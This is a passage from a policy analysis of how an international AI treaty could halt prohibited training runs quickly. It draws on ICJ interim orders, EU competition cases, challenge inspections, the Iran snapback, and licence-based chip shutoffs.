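Governments have obeyed the court's interim orders much less reliably than its judgments. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Constanze Schulte called the record on interim orders "far from satisfactory" but found the record on final judgments good. In a 2023 count, Alexianu found that compliance with interim orders was around 50% and had fallen in recent years, as the court took on more controversial cases. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar rate for the period since LaGrand. According to Garay and colleagues, Russia, Israel and Myanmar have largely ignored the orders in their cases.

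These figures cover various kinds of dispute, and several of the recent ones concern wars. Switching off a data centre would be a smaller concession than ending a military campaign, but a government that had secretly built a cluster to gain a military advantage would probably value the run enough to resist. The court also seems cautious about orders that affect security. *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes an analysis of 49 earlier cases in which states asked for interim measures. The judges granted at least one request in most of these cases, but were less likely to do so when the applicant asked them to order a halt to military action.

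The Ukrainian case also shows that a court can issue an interim order in a dispute it later finds it has no power to decide. In March 2022 the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but they later ruled that they lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's main claims. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order probably lapsed at that point. The blog also notes that the court's rules let it revoke or modify an interim order at any time before the final judgment if the situation changes.

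### Orders against companies

European competition law is closer to an ordinary AI case in one respect, because the Commission addresses its orders to companies with assets and customers in Europe. The Commission may issue an interim measure when a company appears at first sight to have broken the rules and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it used this power for the first time in 18 years, against Broadcom, an American chip maker.

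The Commission suspected Broadcom of pressing manufacturers of television boxes and modems to buy only its chips. It opened formal proceedings on 26 June 2019 and ordered the company on 16 October to stop applying the disputed terms in its contracts with six customers. Broadcom had 30 days to comply. The order was to last up to three years, but the case ended after one year, when Broadcom made binding promises about its future contracts. The Commission never formally decided whether the company had broken the law.

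The order took 112 days, or 142 including the time to comply. That was fast for competition law, where cases often last years. A frontier training run that started the day proceedings opened would have had four days left.

Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, gave the Commission less time. It wanted to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. In July 2021 the Commission opened an in-depth review, during which EU law forbade the companies to complete the merger. Illumina completed it anyway on 18 August. On 29 October the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate under independent managers, continue funding it and not exchange confidential information with it. The Commission issued further orders, prohibited the merger in September 2022, and in July 2023 fined Illumina €432 million for closing the deal too early. It said Illumina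 had weighed a possible fine against the fee it would have owed Grail if the purchase had failed.

The Commission acted 72 days after the merger, but it could still prevent much of the harm because the two businesses had not yet been combined. Illumina made Grail independent again in June 2024, after American authorities had also opposed the merger. A sealed checkpoint would likewise make it possible to go back. But once a developer has copied finished weights to several places, there is no equivalent of keeping Grail under separate managers.

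In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission should never have reviewed the merger, because the national authorities that referred it had no power to review it under their own laws. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then, Illumina had spent almost three years under restrictions that had no valid legal basis. If an AI developer's cluster stood idle for that long, the hardware would lose much of its value because newer chips would have overtaken it. A halt therefore needs a much shorter time limit than the three years in the Broadcom order.

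### How sure the council has to be

An interim order comes early, so it rests on incomplete evidence. *You are OK for now, but we are watching you*, an article on the ICJ, points out that the court has to act at that stage even though both the facts and the applicable law are uncertain. The practical question is how much uncertainty to accept.

Brewster proposes letting WTO panels issue preliminary injunctions at the start of a trade dispute, to stop governments from profiting while the case drags on. A panel would weigh the complainant's injury, multiplied by its chance of winning, against the respondent's loss from suspending its policy, multiplied by the respondent's chance of winning. She would presume that every trade violation causes irreparable harm, because firms may close or invest elsewhere while they wait. Like other WTO rulings, the injunction would take effect unless all members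 voted against it.

For a training run, the calculation also has to include the chance that the halt works. The council should order one if:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × K

Here p is the probability that the run violates the agreement, q is the probability that halting it prevents the harm, H is the harm, and K is the loss from halting a lawful run. The left side is the harm the order is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from a mistaken halt.

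Suppose, using invented numbers, that a violation would cause $10 billion of harm and a wrongful 30-day halt would cost $500 million. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour accounts for $144 million of that cost, and interrupted customers and exposed trade secrets account for the rest. If the council sees a 20% chance of a violation and a 50% chance that the halt would work, the order prevents an expected $1 billion of harm at an expected cost of $400 million, so the council should issue it. If the developer has probably copied a useful checkpoint and the halt has only a 10% chance of working, the order prevents an expected $200 million of harm, which is less than its expected cost, so the council should not issue it.

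The same formula gives the lowest probability of a violation that justifies a halt:

| Chance that the halt prevents the harm | Probability of a violation needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 83% |

A later halt is less likely to work, so a council that waits for better evidence may end up needing much better evidence. Disobedience also raises the amount of evidence needed. If governments obeyed only half of all orders, as they do at the ICJ, q (the chance that a halt works) could hardly exceed 50% even on the first day of a run.

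The size of the harm matters just as much. If the run would produce a model only slightly above the ceiling, with an expected harm of $100 million, the council would need to be 91% sure of a violation even with a 50% chance of success. It could justify a halt on weaker evidence only if it expected the run to continue well past the ceiling. If the harm is $100 trillion, which is still less than the harm of the extinction that MIRI's staff fear, a one in 100,000 probability of a violation is enough. Almost any accusation would then justify closing a data centre. Requiring a plausible case prevents this, because the complainant must produce some evidence of a violation before anyone multiplies its probability by a very large harm.

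A shorter halt costs less if it turns out to be a mistake. If a mistaken three-day halt costs $50 million, the required probability in the first row falls from 9% to 1%. This assumes that inspectors can reach a preliminary answer in three days and that the panel extends the halt when they confirm the suspicion. Inspectors may need longer if the operator has erased its records. A council that acted on suspicions with a 1% chance of being right would be wrong about 99 times for each violation it stopped. Governments would probably stop cooperating long before that, so K should also include the political damage from repeated false alarms.

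A rival could also request halts just to slow a competitor down. National courts discourage this by making the applicant post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction was wrong. Brewster thinks a cash bond would not fit the WTO and suggests that a losing complainant could instead offer trade concessions for as long as the injunction had lasted. In an AI agreement, a complainant might pay for the idle chips or switch off an equal number of its own. Switching off its own chips would take away the time a rival hoped to gain. But a small country with no large clusters could not offer that, and it might hesitate to report a real violation if it had to risk $144 million.

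Brewster considers wrongful injunctions tolerable in trade partly because the WTO cannot itself suspend a policy. The accused government decides whether to obey the injunction or accept retaliation. That choice would be a bigger problem under an AI agreement, because a violator that accepted retaliation would finish its run.

### When the accused ignores an order

An interim order works only if it is obeyed or enforced, and some of the governments most likely to run a secret project are also the least likely to obey. The ICJ can't enforce even its final judgments, as PBS News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026) notes in its coverage of the Myanmar ruling. The United Nations Charter lets the Security Council enforce judgments, but Garay and colleagues report that it has never done so, probably because any permanent member can veto enforcement.

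At a declared site, the agreement could reduce the problem by giving inspectors physical control of the power supply. The order would then take effect when the inspectors cut the power, and the operator would have to expel them or override the equipment to continue. At an undeclared site, the host government has to carry out the order, and if it refuses, only other countries can put pressure on it.

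Disobedience would at least be fairly easy to notice at a large site, since other governments could watch whether its cooling equipment stops. An AI council could therefore rely less on the parties' reports than the ICJ, which depends heavily on what the parties tell it. Under its amended rules, in force since 2 February 2026, the ICJ must normally publish the compliance reports it requests. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) warns that publicity may lead some governments to withhold information and others to write their reports for a public audience.

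A refusal would also be evidence of a violation, because a halt would harm an innocent developer less than a guilty one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the council believes there is a 30% chance of a violation, and that 90% of innocent governments but only 40% of guilty ones would obey. The probability of a violation would rise to 72% after a refusal and fall to 16% after compliance. Innocent governments may refuse more often than this if the site holds military secrets, which would make a refusal weaker evidence. The order would still help the council distinguish guilty governments from innocent ones without first finding out what the chips were doing.

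Other countries can act on an order even if the accused ignores it. Alexianu describes a lawsuit by human rights groups in the Netherlands to stop their government from supplying aircraft parts to Israel, and says the ICJ's order could serve as evidence that the government knew of possible crimes. A similar order against a data centre could give chip suppliers, maintenance firms and cloud companies a legal reason to stop serving it. This would matter most for a developer that depends on foreign technicians or is still waiting for chips, and would hardly affect a state that already has everything it needs for the run. Alexianu makes a similar distinction between Israel, which relies on Western allies, and Russia, which continued its war despite the ICJ's order against it and two General Assembly resolutions that referred to that order.

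Brewster's injunctions would state in advance how much the complainant may retaliate if the other government disobeys. The panel could reduce that amount when it was less sure of the case. An order to stop an AI training run could likewise specify what happens if the machines are still running after 24 hours, so the council would not need a second debate while the run continued.

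## Actions agreed in advance of any violation

The parties to an AI agreement could also settle the response to a violation when they write the agreement. A pre-authorised action is a response that follows a defined event without a new vote to approve it. The agreement specifies the trigger, the action, who carries it out, and how it can be stopped. For example, it might provide that if the monitoring cameras at a declared site go dark for six hours, the technical body sends inspectors the same day unless three quarters of the council object.

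An interim measure also comes before the final decision, but someone first has to judge whether the accusation is plausible and the order proportionate. With a pre-authorised action, the parties make most of those judgments when they draft the agreement. Later, someone only has to establish that the triggering event happened, and a technician can tell from a log whether the cameras were off for six hours. This works only if the trigger is narrow, and a violator can avoid a narrow trigger, for instance by switching the cameras off for five hours at a time. The parties will also fail to foresee some violations, so they would still need a council to handle those that no trigger covers.

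### Voting to stop an inspection

Many pre-authorised actions rely on reverse voting, under which a measure goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses this rule for challenge inspections. The requesting government sends its request to the Executive Council and the head of the technical staff at the same time, and the staff begin preparing as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarter majority of all its members, with neither the accuser nor the accused allowed to vote. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

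Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them abstain, stay away or vote to allow it.

Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Under its terms, a state that accused another of a violation would need at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council to approve an on-site inspection within 96 hours, so 22 members could block one by doing nothing. The 30 votes were a compromise with China, which had wanted a higher hurdle than a simple majority. Once inspectors were at the site, opponents of the inspection would need the votes instead. The inspectors would have to send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection would then continue unless a majority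 of all members voted within 72 hours to end it.

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical convention, but their draft reverses the convention's voting rule by requiring the council's consensus to approve an inspection. Under the original rule, a council of two could not stop an inspection that either member requested. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, neither member could vote. If the site were in a third country, stopping the inspection would take both members' votes, and the member that had requested it could not vote. Each power would in effect have a right to inspect the other, limited mainly by the draft's yearly cap on inspections.

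Two rivals might both find reverse voting hard to accept, but consensus between rivals has a poor record. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission that handled disputes by consensus under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In January 2023 the American government reported that Russia was refusing to reschedule inspections and had not met in the commission since October 2021. Under reverse voting, an inspection would not have needed Russia's agreement, though Russia could still have turned the inspectors away.

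If the book draft's 15-member council used the chemical convention's rule, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes. With the accuser and the accused excluded, any two of the remaining 13 members could keep the inspection going. Under the draft's present rule, the accuser may need eight votes to get an inspection approved.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No government has used the chemical convention's procedure since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has repeatedly accused other parties of violations. The usual explanation is that using it is risky for the accuser. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection in the accuser's country, and if the council finds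 that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

The inspectors might well find nothing even at a site where a violation took place. Wasil and colleagues note that the accused government cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see and may protect installations unrelated to the convention. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. With the 12 hours' notice before they arrive, the government could have five days to prepare.

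Governments have also had milder options, such as asking for clarification or relying on routine inspections. After almost thirty years without a single request, making one would look like a very serious accusation, which makes governments even less likely to try.

Reverse voting prevents a council from delaying an inspection, but it doesn't help if no government is willing to ask for one. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by letting a sensor reading or a random draw trigger some inspections. The technical body would then visit sites routinely, without any government having to accuse another.

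### Treating silence as consent

A warship's crew normally needs permission from the country where a foreign ship is registered before boarding and searching it at sea. Since 2004 the United States has signed agreements with several countries to speed up searches of their ships for weapons of mass destruction and their components. Under the agreement with Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, the United States can presume consent if Liberia does not answer within two hours. A 2005 protocol to the main convention on crimes against shipping lets countries accept a similar rule with a four-hour limit.

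These rules work well when an official is asleep or does not know whom to ask. Liberia usually has little stake in the cargo of a ship that merely flies its flag, whereas a government hiding a training run would refuse at once. An AI agreement could make a refusal trigger a response, such as suspending chip deliveries. It should also start the time limit when the request is sent. Under the 2005 protocol, the four hours begin only when the government acknowledges the request, so a government could gain time by not acknowledging it.

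### How sanctions on Iran came back in 2025

The Security Council has used reverse voting for sanctions too. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return, the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The Western governments wanted to ensure that Russia and China could not veto restoring the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

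Resolution 2231 therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, rather than on whether to restore sanctions. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". Unless the Council adopted a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could veto the continuation of relief, so the United States, the United Kingdom or France could bring the sanctions back alone. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, and diplomats call the mechanism snapback.

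The drafters also anticipated that members might try to avoid the vote. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. The state that had sent the notification could stop the process by reporting that Iran had resolved the issue.

Another procedure in Resolution 2231 favoured Iran if the Council did not act. When the commission that supervised the agreement recommended allowing a nuclear-related sale to Iran, the sale counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. The drafters of an AI agreement would similarly have to decide, for each procedure, whether an activity may proceed or must stop if the responsible body does not act.

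The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because they thought a country that had left was no longer entitled to use snapback. The Council's president took no action, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a stronger claim when they sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four of the nine votes it needed, and nine members voted against it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). On 26 September, Russia and China proposed giving the talks until 18 April 2026, but this also failed (RFE/RL, 2025). According to UN staff, the sanctions returned at midnight GMT, which was the evening of 27 September in New York.

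This was much faster than in 2006, when 322 days passed between the IAEA's vote to report Iran and the first sanctions. But the 30 days began only when a government chose to start them. Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits since 2019, in response to the American withdrawal, and the three European governments waited six years to use snapback, until less than two months before it expired. They had reason to hesitate, because Iran had warned, as Resolution 2231 records, that it would stop honouring its commitments if the sanctions came back. Using the mechanism would therefore probably have ended the agreement it was meant to protect.

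An AI agreement whose only automatic response was severe would probably have the same problem. Governments would be more willing to trigger a small response, such as an inspection. If the technical body controlled the trigger, the response would not depend on governments' willingness.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. Their main argument, according to Sedehi, is that the Europeans opened the 2015 agreement's dispute procedure in 2020 but never completed it. That procedure gave a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board 15 days each, and then gave the commission five more. If these steps ran one after another, they took 50 days before anyone could notify the Security Council. The three governments also accuse the Europeans of bad faith and of breaking their own promises on trade with Iran.

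The Europeans reply that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification. Its wording supports them, although the agreement annexed to it contains the longer procedure. Sedehi also notes that the Europeans once rejected Iran's reasons for cutting back its commitments because Iran had not completed that same procedure.

Everything else depends on whether the notification was valid. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, but one of its paragraphs cancels this expiry if the sanctions have already returned. Iran still insisted in a letter of 2 December 2026 that the resolution and all its mechanisms had ended on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. Nobody has the authority to settle the question for everyone. When UN staff updated the sanctions committee's website to show that the sanctions were back, Russia demanded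 that they remove the announcement.

Governments that accept the snapback can enforce the sanctions, and the European Union restored its own within days. The measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. But much of the system for supervising them does not work. The sanctions committee has the same 15 members as the Security Council and uses a no-objection rule, under which a proposal passes if no member objects within ten days. This resembles reverse voting, but a single objection stops the proposal, so every member has a veto.

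By September 2026 the committee still had no chair. China and Russia had rejected all eight experts UN staff proposed in April to monitor the sanctions, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year, although 11 members voted for it. A week earlier, the Russian ambassador had said Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

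Discussing Iran at the UN now takes a vote. Russia and China opposed holding a meeting in June 2026 and lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the UN's record. They could not veto the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. Liberia proposed that the UN's staff report on the sanctions temporarily, to fill the gap left by the committee.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* called this largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. When the Council met on 27 October, the agency's inspectors in Iran were working only at the Bushehr power plant, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). It is hard to tell how much pressure the snapback has added, because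 Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites before it, another war began in February 2026, and the United States has extensive sanctions of its own.

Under the snapback, no member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions, but Russia and China could still block the appointments that make sanctions work, because those required new decisions. An AI agreement would therefore have to appoint its inspectors, experts and committee chairs in advance and keep them in office until the parties agree on successors. It should also state who certifies that a trigger has occurred and whether a government must complete any other procedure first.

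Thirty days would also be too long for many training runs. In that time, 10,000 H100s could reach the report draft's ceiling ten times over, and 1,000 H100s would finish a run of that size a day before the sanctions began. The 146-day frontier run would leave 116 days for detection. On Gan's assumption about discovery, for a 90% chance of discovering the run in time, the average detection delay could be no more than about 50 days, even if the sanctions worked the day they took effect.

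### Earlier proposals for punishment without a veto

The argument about timing dates from the start of nuclear arms control. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the United States representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The treaty would set out punishments for specified violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch told the commission. He thought the time between a violation and the response would be too short for a long discussion.

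Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed keeping the veto and starting with a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones. Only the United States had such weapons at the time, and under Baruch's plan it would have kept them until the controls were working. The Soviet government was building its own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors across its territory. It also had good reason to fear losing the veto, because the United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the United Nations. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

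Some American officials disliked the clause on punishment too. Dean Acheson, who had led the group behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the clause would add nothing to the treaty and make a Soviet refusal almost certain. Punishing a great power for building nuclear weapons would probably have meant war, and governments would have decided for themselves whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule.

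Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, later proposed a milder version. The Security Council would adopt a legally binding resolution that applied to any state the agency found in non-compliance from then on. That state would automatically have to give inspectors wider access and suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction until the agency had cleared it. If it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear material and equipment it had acquired as a member would stay under inspection. Goldschmidt hoped governments would accept such a rule more readily while nobody knew which state it would affect first.

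The Security Council has not adopted the resolution. Every permanent member would have to give up some of its freedom to protect an ally or bargain over individual cases, and any of them could veto the proposal. States without nuclear weapons have also been wary of new restrictions on enrichment while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Even if the resolution had been in force in 2002, it would have cut at most 455 days from the 1,591 between the exposure of Iran's programme and the first sanctions, because it would have taken effect only after the agency's board made its finding.

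Snapback probably got through the Council in 2015 because it required less of the permanent members than an AI agreement would. It applied only to Iran, expired after ten years and was part of an agreement that gave the country something in return. Under an AI agreement, the American and Chinese governments would have to accept automatic responses to their own violations. That would be harder to secure, but they might agree if each worried more about the other's secret runs than about inspections at home.

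### How often an automatic trigger would be wrong

An action that follows its trigger automatically also follows a false alarm. Suppose that the technical body tests 500 declared sites every week for signs of a prohibited run, and that each test of a law-abiding site has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. The numbers are invented, but the error rate would be good for a new kind of sensor. If nobody is breaking the rules, the calculation is:

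500 sites × 52 weeks × 0.001 = 26 false triggers a year

If the tests also caught one real violation a year, only one alarm in 27 would be genuine, and governments would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

The technical body could instead require two independent signals in the same week, such as an unusual pattern of power consumption and an unusual pattern of network traffic. If each is wrong 0.1% of the time, both are wrong together once in a million tests:

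500 sites × 52 weeks × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.026 false triggers a year

That is about 0.03 a year, or one false trigger every 38 years. This rate holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent, but real sensors often share causes of error. For example, a power failure or a faulty software update might disturb both. If only 1% of one sensor's false alarms coincided with a false alarm from the other, there would be 0.26 false triggers a year, ten times as many. At 10%, there would be 2.6.

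Requiring two signals also means missing more violations. If each sensor has an 80% chance of noticing a prohibited run in a given week, both notice it only 64% of the time, so the share of violations missed that week rises from 20% to 36%. Longer runs give the sensors more chances. The table shows the probability of at least one trigger, assuming that each week's result is independent of the others:

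| Chance that one sensor notices the run in a week | 4 weeks, one signal | 4 weeks, two signals | 20 weeks, one signal | 20 weeks, two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 68% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 59% | 15% | 99% | 56% |

Requiring a second signal makes detection only slightly less likely when the sensors are good, except in the shortest runs, which may finish before the first weekly test. It makes detection much less likely when the sensors are poor or the violator is good at hiding. In the bottom row, the two-signal rule misses a frontier run, which lasts about 20 weeks, almost half the time. The violator also has to fool only one of the two sensors, and if it learned to do so every week, the rule would never trigger, however long the run lasted.

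### Which actions to make automatic

The technical body could let a single signal trigger an action that imposes little burden, such as an inspection, and require two signals for a more burdensome one. Across 500 sites, 26 unnecessary inspections a year would average about one per site every 19 years. These inspections would need their own allowance, because a country with half the sites would have 13 a year from false alarms alone, and the report draft caps challenge inspections at 20.

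Suspending chip deliveries would suit a two-signal trigger. Under the report draft, the technical body could suspend them by withholding approval of chip transfers, without waiting for national governments to write new export rules. If the alarm proved false, the customer would get its chips a few weeks late. The suspension would not stop a run on chips already installed, but it would give a government that wanted to expand its clusters a reason to clear up the suspicion quickly. A similar trigger would be much more effective if chips stopped working unless their permission was renewed.

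The accused government could also lose its vote on the case automatically. This takes no resources to carry out, and the council can restore the vote if the accusation fails. But in a council of two, the other member would decide the case alone. The United States and China would therefore probably accept such a rule only if a neutral panel could review the decision.

A set of automatic responses might look like this:

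| Trigger | Action | Who acts | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal of a prohibited run | Inspection within 24 hours | Technical body | Three quarters of the council object within 12 hours |
| Two independent signals, or a refusal to admit inspectors | No new AI chips for the country | Technical body | Inspectors report that the site complies |
| Inspectors report a run above the ceiling | The accused government loses its vote on the case | Chair of the council | A neutral panel rejects the report |

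Switching off the machines is a harder case. A short automatic halt would keep the run from advancing while inspectors travelled to the site, but wrongly halting a large cluster for a month can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Two signals might justify a halt of a day or two, but someone would have to review the evidence before extending it.

Military force is unsuitable for an automatic trigger. Nobody can reverse an attack on a data centre, so even one false alarm in 38 years could be too many, and a third country that wanted a war could try to fake the signals. Governments are also reluctant to commit in advance to fighting. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one NATO member counts as an attack on all, but each member still takes only "such action as it deems necessary". An automatic attack would in theory be a strong deterrent, because no leader could lose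 their nerve at the last moment, but only if potential violators believed it would happen. Few governments would believe that the United States or China would bomb the other because two sensors both indicated a violation.

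## Making each run depend on a permission that can lapse

With inspections, interim orders and automatic triggers, a run continues unless someone or something acts to stop it. An AI agreement could reverse this by allowing developers to train only while they hold a lapsing permission, which expires unless someone renews it. If the council cannot agree on a renewal, the developer has to stop. A government that wants its run to continue then has a reason to answer questions quickly, whereas under the ordinary procedure it gains by stalling.

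For a run that holds such a permission, the timeliness condition becomes:

detection delay + time left on the permission < completion time

A permission that can lapse eliminates review time because the authority can decline to renew it without first establishing a violation. It eliminates implementation time only if the machines stop on the expiry date. It also makes violations easier to prove, because an inspector who finds a run without a valid permission does not have to work out how many FLOP it has used.

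If the authority renewed the permission just before it became suspicious, the time left is the full term. The table shows how much computation a cluster could do in one term, as a multiple of the report draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and again assuming 40% utilisation:

| Cluster | 1-day term | 7-day term | 30-day term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 0.03 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 H100s | 0.34 | 2.4 | 10 |
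| 100,000 H100s | 3.4 | 24 | 103 |

To keep 100,000 chips below the ceiling, each permission would have to last less than seven hours. Frontier runs are easier to contain. A run the size of Grok 4's is 500 times the ceiling, so if permissions lasted a week, a suspected run could advance by at most 5% before its permission expired. On Gan's assumption about discovery, the average detection delay could then be 60 days, about the same as with a three-day interim order. But the permission would expire on time even if the council argued for six months.

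A council could not vote on every data centre every week, so the technical body would have to handle renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that approvals could be automatic in normal conditions, with the authority refusing them when the risk is high. This saves work, but if software renews every permission unless someone objects, a prohibited run can again continue because nobody objects. Each renewal should therefore require a recent inspection result, so that a missing result blocks it. The inspection must also be able to detect a prohibited run, or the authority will keep renewing the violator's permission.

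### Approval before a run starts

Under MIRI's draft report, a training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who first check that the code uses only methods from a list kept by the technical body. If the developer does not give the body's staff enough access to the data, they can reject the run. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. Either country's inspectors may withhold approval or demand modifications.

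An accused government can veto a penalty in the council, but a single refusal during the inspectors' review is now enough to stop a violator from starting a new run. However, the approval covers the whole run. Once training starts, the technical body needs evidence of worrying abilities or behaviour to order a pause, so the developer can continue if there is doubt. Inspectors could instead approve the run in stages. For example, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 15 days on 1,000 H100s. They could divide it into five parts of about three days each and examine the latest checkpoint and the site's records before approving the next part.

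The draft also puts the burden on the operator by requiring chips to be off if the technical body cannot verify their use. But either council member can veto the body's decisions, so the United States or China could presumably keep its own site running.

The draft's rule on chip transfers works in a similar way. It requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, even for transfers within a party's own territory. Sales and transfers between parties have a presumption of approval, and those to countries outside the agreement have a presumption of denial. Chip-making equipment is harder to move, since even a transfer between parties needs the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the agreement. These rules would make it harder to assemble a second cluster for a half-finished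 run. They would not affect chips already in place, and 10,000 H100s could reach the ceiling almost five times during the 14 days. The draft also allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, and a violator might use this exception to move its chips because the technical body verifies such transfers only afterwards.

European Union merger law has a comparable rule. Companies planning a large merger may not complete it until the European Commission has cleared it, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover if they complete it early. To protect companies from delays, the law also treats a merger as approved if the Commission misses the deadline for its first review, normally 25 working days. Automatic approval makes sense for mergers because most of them do little harm. An AI agreement should copy the duty to wait but not the automatic approval, which would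 let a government get its run approved by delaying the decision.

Merger control also shows that a company can ignore a requirement to get permission, since Illumina bought Grail without waiting for clearance. A government that wanted a prohibited model badly enough could likewise start training without approval or continue after its approval expired.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Chips could enforce the permission themselves by working only while they have a valid digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. Once a chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains a new licence.

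*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the most detailed design, with thousands of small security circuits built into every AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the operator sends to the licensing authority. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. If the signature matches the public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit, the circuit adds a certain number of operations to its allowance. Because the random number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old licence.

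The circuit subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks an essential part of the chip, such as data routing, until the operator sends a new number and receives another licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Someone trying to use the chip without a licence would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts those circuits control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an H100.

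Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The report draft lists remote deactivation by the council among the possible ways to control chips, but they point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. An owner who cuts the chip off also cuts off its next licence, so the chip stops when the current one expires. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chip does not need an internet connection because the licence can arrive by any channel, so an operator could carry it into an isolated military site on a storage device.

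A basic licence of this kind counts operations regardless of purpose, so it applies equally to chips training a model and chips running one for customers. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective system, in which a second processor sits next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors its work. Chips in different places could pass on records of how much computation had gone into a model, and only runs above a threshold would need a licence. The records matter because a developer could otherwise split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the threshold, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note.

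People could not review every licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand circuits that need two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. Inspectors would have to decide periodically what a site may do, and computers would issue licences accordingly. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies licensing to AI agents already in use, separates the two steps in the same way. A slow process sets a computing budget and a fast local one enforces it, so the chip never has to contact the authority in the middle of a task.

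### Who would hold the keys

Whoever can sign licences decides which chips run. If one government held the only signing key, it could switch off every other country's chips. The parties could instead share the signing power. Petrie and colleagues mention that a licence might need a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority or from all of them.

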